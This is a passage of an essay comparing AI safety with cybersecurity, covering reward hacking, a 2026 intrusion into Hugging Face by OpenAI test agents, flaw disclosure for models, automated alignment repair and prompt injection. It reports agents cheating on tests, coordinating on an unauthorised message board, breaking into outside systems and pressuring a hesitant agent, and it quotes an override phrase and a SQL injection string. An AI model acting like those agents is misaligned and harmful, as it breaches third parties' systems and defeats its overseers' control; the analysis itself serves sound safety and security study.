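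Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had earlier given a reason that does not depend on an opponent. A program may have a dozen flaws that are not serious in ordinary use but become serious when an attacker finds and combines them all. Soares expected that an intelligent search for the best way to meet an objective would do the same, because the highest scores often lie in extreme situations that the designers never pictured. This is Coral's point about optimisation, applied to a search inside the AI system.

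Bartha's test helps here because the two sides are partly defending different conclusions. One is that developers should attack their own scoring rules before training a model on them. Security teams attack their own systems because something will search for the gaps. Training also searches for gaps, so this conclusion applies to AI. Another conclusion is that a new alignment method will probably fail the way an amateur's cipher does. Amateur ciphers fail because skilled people study the particular design and keep trying until they break it. Pope is right that nobody does this in training, so this conclusion needs other support.

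Pope advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He didn't claim this was easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. The defender asked whether the advice just meant using the true reward function. Another commenter pointed out that a model can have opportunities after training that it never had during training.

OpenAI has since given examples of how hard the advice is to follow. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent asked to re-create a software library without seeing the original found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, but that cheating had still increased over the training runs behind the July incident. It also noted that a hidden shortcut is sometimes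 what a developer wants, which makes the boundary hard to draw. This fits Pope's account of the mechanism, since the bad habits grew where the reward was wrong. It also supports his critics, because a careful developer overlooked gaps that a strong search then found.

Some people who compare alignment to security want to avoid a contest with the AI altogether. Arbital proposes that developers should design their AI so that it never comes into conflict with them. If a computation starts searching for ways to outwit its programmers, something has already gone wrong. Adding a guard at that point would be like building a small refrigerator into a toaster to cool the toast. Arbital also suggests asking whether the AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its limited knowledge and power are keeping people safe, and the developers should build something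 else.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with the aim but thought it gave security a smaller role. He preferred to build systems that try to do what people want, keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, or not build them at all. He thought securing a hostile and far more powerful AI should come last. He wrote that any detector for misalignment would have to be very reliable, but that at first it would face random failures rather than an attacker. Any of those failures might create an attacker. On his account, developers start with a reliability problem and face a security problem only if they fail to solve it.

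### A persuasive user and a dishonest test-taker

Lin and colleagues classify a failure as a matter of AI safety if the harm was unintended and of AI security if it came from a deliberate attack. Suppose a user presents a request as a scene in a novel and gets a model to explain something its developer has forbidden. This is an attack, and therefore a security failure, if the user is a criminal, but not if the user really is a novelist. Yet both typed the same words and received the same answer, and the developer would repair the model in the same way. The user's intent mainly affects what the company should do about the user, such as closing the account.

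Qi and colleagues distinguish between protecting the world from an AI system and protecting the system from malicious outsiders. When a criminal extracts dangerous advice from the system, the failure fits both categories, because a malicious outsider has caused the system to harm the world.

No malicious user is involved when a model games its scoring, and many such cases are plain safety failures. In an old example that OpenAI recalls, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It learned this by trial and error, without breaking into anything, because the rules gave points for targets.

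The agent that copied the software library is harder to classify. The hidden library was a valuable asset and the test set-up had a vulnerability, so the case meets Lin and colleagues' definition of a security problem if there was also an adversary who meant to exploit the library. Before copying it, the agent generated reasoning about whether doing so might be a "grading integrity issue" and concluded that it was fine. If that amounts to meaning to exploit the library, the case is a security problem, even though it arose from the same sort of faulty reward as the boat's circling. A definition based on intent therefore counts some cases of reward hacking as security problems and excludes others, depending on whether a model's written reasoning shows intent.

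### The intrusion into Hugging Face

This question stopped being hypothetical on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. At that stage, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't know which language model powered the agents, or whether "the attackers" had used a hosted model or downloaded one.

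The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so there were no attackers in the usual sense. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program in a specified way and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

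Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the discussion the longer they reasoned about a task.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

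Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the required strings without doing the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each string. They went into Hugging Face looking for clues about how to fool the scorer. As OpenAI explains, its version of the scorer made no such check, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

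OpenAI's technical report instead emphasises that agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, and in both the agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the tools had to pick one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that most agents had both reasons.

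The inquiry had other limits. OpenAI confined it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published. The investigators admitted that, while drafting, they had considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stood by their findings.

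Nobody involved has claimed that the agents meant to do damage. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and very few others whose scruples had much effect. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the first working Hugging Face credentials. Platformer reported that a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases of agents even briefly considering telling a human about the hacking.

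This is unusual behaviour for an adversary. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into outside systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran models with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. Better instructions wouldn't make a committed intruder harmless. These are OpenAI's own figures, partly from preliminary experiments, and the surrounding software changed along with the instructions. Still, they suggest the behaviour depended heavily on circumstances.

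### Who knew what, and what to call it

The two companies took a week to discover that they were dealing with the same event. OpenAI had also missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
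| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym and advise that the test needn't stop | |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, make repairs and let testing resume | |
| 11–13 July | Doesn't yet know of the intrusion | Detects the intrusion and locks the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data | Announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were |
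| 19 July | Investigates an alert about its own systems and sees no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) named the exchange of 20 July as his favourite detail. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have exposed credentials cancelled and learned from the reply that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

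Hugging Face had suffered a security breach by any ordinary standard, because something had read its data without permission. Its staff responded as they would have to a criminal gang, and they didn't need to know whether a person was giving the orders. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) also described the event as a security incident. Its later investigation traced the cause to training that had reinforced cheating and unauthorised communication, and to a test that had then given persistent models tasks they couldn't complete. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summed up the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

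The intent-based definitions can't classify the intrusion until someone decides whose intent counts. If only human intent counts, the whole intrusion was a safety failure, and the people who locked the agents out of Hugging Face were doing safety work. If a model's intent also counts, the intrusion was a security failure. But then so is any case in which a model knowingly works around its rules, and much of what people fear from misaligned AI would fall outside AI safety.

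During the intrusion, one AI agent played the role of the persuasive user, pressing another to break its rules, with no human attacker in the exchange. OpenAI reports that the second agent had noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and had paused. The first agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

The labels "cybersecurity" and "AI safety" would be more useful if applied to the work rather than the event. Keeping intruders out of Hugging Face is cybersecurity, whether the intruders are people or AI agents. Finding out why training produced models that broke in, and fixing the cause, is AI safety. Containing the agents during a test draws on both fields. A single event can therefore belong to both, and a company can't handle it by assigning it to one department.

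OpenAI's experience in early July shows the danger of doing so. On 5 July its responders found what looked like a compromised server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the next day they reported the main flaw to the software's maker. This security work was quick and fairly thorough, but OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

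In that respect the agents met the definition of an adversary, because they adapted when somebody defended a weak point. They did so partly because some of their training had taken place while the earlier board and internet access were available. The repairs had deleted the old messages from the server but had not changed the models' weights.

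## Can a flaw in a learned system be found, reported and patched?

The flaw that OpenAI's responders reported on 6 July 2026 was in ordinary software, and software companies have had about 30 years to learn how to handle such reports. The agents' tendency to look for flaws also needed repair, but the usual procedure for reporting and patching was designed for code, not model weights.

### The life of a software flaw

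Williams-King and colleagues give the example of a program in the language C that reserves 100 slots in memory, numbered 0 to 99, and keeps another value directly after them. One line then writes a 7 into slot 100. No such slot exists, but C doesn't check, so the 7 replaces the neighbouring value. To see how this could matter, suppose the program runs a website, visitors choose the slot, and the neighbouring value records whether the visitor is an administrator. Anyone who chooses slot 100 can then take over the site.

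Somebody has to find a flaw before it can be fixed, preferably somebody who will report it. ThreatCluster's *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reposts a firewall vendor's account of one such discovery. Researchers at Code White, a German security company, wanted a way to take control of the vendor's firewalls in authorised test attacks. They found a flaw that let outsiders send unauthorised commands to the firewall's database, and they reported it through the vendor's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations set up a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach the people who can fix the problem. The finder normally keeps the flaw secret until those people have had time to act, which security professionals call coordinated disclosure.

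The flaw also gets a public number. Code White's became CVE-2020-15504 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that a scanning tool can use these numbers to identify a known flaw without attacking anything. If the tool recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, it can look that version up, find CVE-2017-9788 and tell the owner to update.

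To repair the website, an engineer requests slot 100, sees the program fail, and traces the failure to the line that writes without checking the slot number. The patch adds a check that the number is between 0 and 99. Anyone who reads the new line can confirm that it rejects all other numbers. The engineer also writes a regression test that requests slot 100 and passes only if the program rejects the request. Every later version has to pass this test. Customers then install the patch, which works the same way on every copy.

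The procedure fixes one flaw at a time. According to Williams-King and colleagues, ordinary professional code contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, and memory errors like this one make up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The check on this set of slots does not protect the next set in the same program. To remove the whole class of error, developers have to switch to a language that prevents it or prove their code correct, which takes enormous effort.

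### The same steps for a language model

Some of OpenAI's recent models mentioned goblins too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this unusually harmless flaw through more than one generation of models. Almost every step differs from the corresponding step in the website's case.

A single mention of a goblin doesn't show that a model is flawed, because the user may have asked for a fairy tale. OpenAI had to measure the share of answers in everyday use that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and decide that it was too high. It found that most mentions of frogs, by contrast, were legitimate. The same prompt can also produce a goblin on one run and none on the next, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random. The engineer with the C program had neither difficulty, because slot 100 fails every time and a stranger should never become an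 administrator.

A useful report also has to identify what failed. The version number was enough for the web server, but Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's own website and through other companies' products, such as Cursor. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location to repair a fault effectively. Most of the reporting systems the researchers examined collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

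Spring and colleagues, who included analysts at CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, asked what would happen if flaws in learned systems got CVE numbers. One of their examples was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two popular person-detecting models. They noted that every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would have open CVE entries on the day of its release. Severity scores would do little to help sort these entries. The group gave the maximum score of 10 to a weakness common to models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, because the scoring rules call for a reasonable worst case and such a model could be used in a car.

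Several of CERT/CC's own analysts would have preferred to file the problem as a general category of weakness. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, but the only known remedy was defence in depth.

People usually say the comparison fails at diagnosis. Spring and colleagues wrote that researchers "do not know what lines of code to change", and that is still broadly true of the weights. OpenAI did find a cause for the goblins, though. It had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and one of the reward signals in that training scored answers that mentioned creatures above otherwise similar answers. That signal is the closest equivalent to a faulty line of code, but it was in the training set-up, not in the model. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training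 can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Correcting the line in the C program removes the flaw the next time the program runs, but OpenAI's corrections could only help models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt.

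Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the vulnerability in place. The instruction about goblins is clearly a mitigation. Retraining is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that its changes made goblins "less likely", which sounds like a mitigation, but calling retraining a fix has a precedent. Apple resolved a numbered vulnerability in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple didn't release the details, so nobody outside the company knows whether the flaw disappeared or became rarer.

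A model can pass a regression test by luck, because the test only samples its answers. Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in 2 per cent of answers, and after retraining the developer sees none in 100 test answers. An unchanged model would produce the same clean result with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The developer needs about 150 clean answers to bring that probability below 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, the developer needs about 30,000 clean answers, and the test questions have to resemble those that users will ask.

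Distributing a fix can be easier than for ordinary software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, whereas a firewall vendor has to wait for customers to install the update. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, nobody can recall them. Spring and colleagues found that even listing the copies and descendants of one popular image model would be difficult. The owners of those copies also can't rely on a version number to tell whether they are affected. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that learned systems are more likely to be tailored to their users, so finding out whether a flaw is present may require trying the attack. It therefore recommends publishing working attacks with disclosures more often, which would help defenders test their systems but would also help attackers.

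### How well do the repairs work?

Retraining can greatly reduce how often a model fails in a particular way, and in 2026 developers began to automate the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger test, in which teams of five AI agents tried to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and privacy violations.

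The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and repaired small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and from training on the test questions.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

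closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark would therefore close 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which gives uneven repairs a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a method closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57 per cent and the geometric mean 40 per cent. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero.

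The agents found methods that improved these scores for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then checked the repairs in several other ways.

| What could be wrong with the repair | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It works only on the benchmarks used to develop it | A further benchmark that the agents never saw | Better than the original model on all ten failures |
| It works only in test questions with a fixed format | Petri, a tool that stages conversations of 1, 3 and 5 turns to provoke bad behaviour | Better for almost every failure and length |
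| It works only on small models | Repeating the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Gains remained |
| It damages other abilities | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Abilities largely preserved |
| Later training undoes it | None | Unknown |

This is much better evidence than a patch that stops one known jailbreak, but it still shows only lower rates. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception. If a model had originally given deceptive answers in 40 per cent of test cases, it would still give them in 6 per cent. Sycophancy seems to have been harder to reduce. In the runs Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete teams closed 23 or 29 per cent of the gap, depending on the comparison.

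The check on other abilities was fairly lenient. It rejected a method only if the model's score was clearly worse after allowing for chance, so small losses could pass, and it covered only three of the many abilities a user might care about. The paper's wording on this seems to have become more cautious. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and referred to "preserving" general capability. The later version drops "Reliably", limits the claim to well-characterised failures and changes "preserving" to "largely preserving".

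Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on. For deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap. But the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is, and some agents exploited this. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An unrepaired C program would fail the test for slot 100 however many times it was resubmitted.

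When the agents worked against a single benchmark, their repairs didn't generalise to others, much like the yearly filters on one organisation's website. Results on several benchmarks can also be misleading. In extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged to be novel. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In Petri's conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

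Repairing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. Some researchers had found that it reduces sycophancy and jailbreaks, but Africa and Mani found in 2026 that it can also entrench misaligned tendencies the model already has.

For this reason, Chen and colleagues had their agent tackle all ten failures together when they moved to a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent's solutions were not allowed to make any of the ten failures significantly worse, make the model refuse harmless requests more often, or make it better at recognising tests. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions.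 The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached a Petri score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimising for Petri and the score covers only the ten chosen failures, so the close scores don't show that the two models were almost equally safe.

The most serious gap may be the failures that nobody has measured. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even well-behaved automated researchers could produce work with systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, leaving developers confident in a misaligned model. Benchmarks reduce this risk for known failures because the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the research. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to problems without a good test, and some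 dangerous behaviours may be too new or too rare to have one.

### What bounties and disclosure rules assume

Software companies hire red teams to attack their systems and offer bounties to anyone else who finds a flaw. Both practices are based on the assumption that a flaw is a distinct thing, that another person can reproduce it, and that somebody can remove it. Coordinated disclosure is also based on the assumption that keeping a flaw secret for a while is worthwhile because a fix is coming.

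These assumptions still suit the conventional software around a model. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that performs a harmful action. The programme excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of text planted by an outsider that hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

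The 50 per cent rule keeps out many reports of one-off accidents, but it suits learned systems poorly. OpenAI doesn't specify a number of runs. If its staff tried a hijack ten times, one that works half the time would have about a 38 per cent chance of falling short of five successes. A hijack that works 10 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail the check, yet it would capture about 100 agents if it were planted where 1,000 would read it.

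OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private schemes instead. In July 2026, it raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). The company sets the challenge in advance, so testers have something close to a pass mark for open-ended behaviour and can agree on whether a jailbreak succeeded. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to remove the weakness.

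*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes a bounty at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, whose organisers tried to write rules that required statistical evidence. They used the model card, a document describing a model, to define what the model was supposed to do, and paid for reports that used a set of test cases to show it violating a statement in the card. This defines a flaw in a learned system better than a single striking screenshot does, but it also gives developers a reason to promise very little in the model card. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes more detailed model cards, a scope that can grow as people discover new kinds of problem, and an independent panel to settle disputes. These changes might make it harder for developers to avoid flaw reports by keeping their promises vague.

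In Britain, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute have proposed principles for what they call Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Professional Security reports that the principles draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* says the two bodies saw the AI companies' new bounties as potentially useful.

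Many researchers who find a flaw struggle even to find someone to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reports. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. Longpre and colleagues looked at 12 prominent reporting systems and found that forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately to warn them all.

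Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting AI flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. A reporter first says whether harm has already happened, whether a malicious actor could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Other reports can go to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. The form covers accidents as well as attacks because it extends CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability (conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of security policy) to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. A demonstration version is public, and security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to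 measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

Better reporting forms won't settle how long someone who finds a flaw should keep it secret. Spring and colleagues observed that researchers who attack learned systems usually publish without warning anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want these researchers to have a safe way to report privately, and say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. That is a good argument for a period of secrecy, if the fix covers more than the reported wording. Public knowledge alone doesn't guarantee a fix. Williams-King and colleagues note that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode OpenAI models' standing instructions for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI then trained its models to rank some instructions above others,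 but later jailbreaks still exploited the same confusion.

### What learned systems tolerate

So far the comparison has mostly favoured written software, but learned systems tolerate changes that would ruin other machines. A developer can double the amount of training data, or the size of the model, and usually get something that works at least as well. An engineer who doubled the size of a rocket's fuel tanks would probably destroy the rocket. The C program is just as fragile, since changing one digit in the patch so that it allows slots up to 100 would reopen the hole.

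This tolerance makes automated repair practical. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many methods that altered the model's weights without anyone choosing the individual changes, and still end up with models that could do mathematics and follow instructions. Few written programs would still work after being changed that way. Retraining also improved behaviour on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, whereas the check on one set of slots protects only those slots. A patch gives near certainty about one hole, but for a failure that turns up in thousands of slightly different forms, such as sycophancy, I expect most engineers would prefer the partial improvement that retraining gives across many.

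The usual reply to the rocket example is that people who compare alignment to rocketry are thinking about steering, which the example doesn't address. A rocket that doubles the thrust of its course corrections will still fly, but it will miss the moon. Similarly, a model may keep all its abilities through a change in training but lose the behaviour that made it safe.

The evidence suggests some of the tolerance does extend to safety. In Pope's RoBERTa example, more training text improved what the model learned. The repairs in Chen and colleagues' study also worked on larger models, though the researchers applied the training method again to each one. This shows that the method carries over, but a developer still has to apply it and test the result each time.

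The same tolerance helps unwanted behaviour persist. The goblins remained after the Nerdy personality was gone and became more common in a model that had never had it. The cheating behind the Hugging Face intrusion also grew despite OpenAI's repairs. In addition, ability tests mostly measure average performance, which a few bad answers hardly affect, while an attacker needs only the inputs that still fail. A developer who doubles a model's training data can therefore be fairly confident that it will still write code, but has to repeat the safety tests to find out whether earlier repairs still work.

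## Can an untrusted model be confined from outside?

A developer who can't remove a weakness from a model's weights may still be able to limit the damage it does. The argument for treating AI safety as cybersecurity assumes that people can confine a component they can't trust. Prompt injection is a good test of that assumption. An attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator had written them. Engineers often explain prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now calls that comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection may never have one.

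### The attack on databases and its repair

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. A careless website might look up a user by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks:

```
select * from users where username = 'maria'
```

A visitor who types `'; drop table users; --` instead of a name turns the command into this:

```
select * from users where username = ''; drop table users; --'
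```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early. If the database accepts several commands at once, it searches for a user with an empty name and then deletes the table of users. The two hyphens make the database ignore the leftover quotation mark. The visitor was meant to supply only data, but the database runs part of it as an instruction.

The website could reject any name with a quotation mark in it, but that would lock out everyone called O'Brien. The proper repair is a parameterised query:

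```
select * from users where username = ?
```

The website sends this command and the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the question mark, so the text can't change what the command does. The database searches for a user named `'; drop table users; --` and finds no match. Nobody has to recognise the text as an attack, so the repair also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

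The comparison with language models dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and answer "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection. Four days later, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

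### Why the same repair doesn't work

David C illustrates the difficulty with an imagined recruiting system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The system prompts a language model to score each CV against the employer's requirements. One applicant hides a line in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

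The instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that the software represents as numbers, so the developer cannot keep them separate as the website does with its query. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, and no earlier step determines which tokens are commands. The software then picks a next token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation.

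The developer can put markers around the CV and train the model to disregard any commands between them. David C recommends measures like this, which make attacks harder. However, the model processes the markers as tokens along with the rest of the text, so they make it less likely to obey the hidden line but don't rule it out. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective, since an attacker can keep rewording the line.

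The CV also has to influence the answer. A database can look up a username without interpreting it, but a recruiting model is useful only if "I managed 40 engineers" raises the candidate's score. The model also has to distinguish a reference, such as "My last manager says you should interview me", from something close to an order, such as "You should interview me", based on the wording alone.

Parameterised queries work because the database handles commands and values separately. A language model doesn't separate them, which is a critical disanalogy by Bartha's test.

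### What the NCSC wrote in 2023

The NCSC is sometimes said to have once held the opposite view, largely because of an article by the security company ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The article reported on a warning that the agency published on 30 August 2023. The phrase in the headline seems to be ThreatDown's own, as does the article's claim that prompt injection is "not very different" from attacks such as SQL injection.

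David C's post for the NCSC, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, supported the opposite view. He described SQL injection as an attack that engineers generally understand and now see much less often, but he thought testing language models might need different techniques, closer to manipulating people. He also cited research suggesting that a model inherently can't distinguish an instruction from the data that comes with it, and wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology".

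The NCSC has probably edited the post since, because its current wording differs slightly from a passage that The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* quoted at the time. But The Record also quoted the sentence about instructions and data, so the original post included that point. Neither news report quotes the agency as predicting a new SQL injection.

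In 2023, David C wrote that there were "as yet" no surefire mitigations for prompt injection. By December 2025 he saw a good chance that there would never be a proper one, which was a smaller change than a reversal. He also directly attacked the comparison with SQL injection. He had noticed that many professionals with experience of securing websites assumed the two attacks were conceptually similar. Somebody who believes that may wait for the equivalent of a parameterised query, or buy a product sold as one, and meanwhile connect the model to systems it shouldn't be able to reach. David C's evidence is his conversations with colleagues, though, and he doesn't name a breach that the comparison caused.

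He keeps one part of the comparison, because he fears that companies will build language models into most of their applications as carelessly as they did SQL. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. His warning applies even though language models and databases process commands differently, because it concerns how companies adopt technology.

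### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C proposes a different comparison, with an old problem called the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. It had permission to write files in the directory where it stored them, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in.

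*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on the same story, describes how a customer names the billing file as the place for the notes. The operating system checks that the compiler has permission to write to that file, and the compiler then overwrites the bills, even though the customer had no permission to touch them. The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request.

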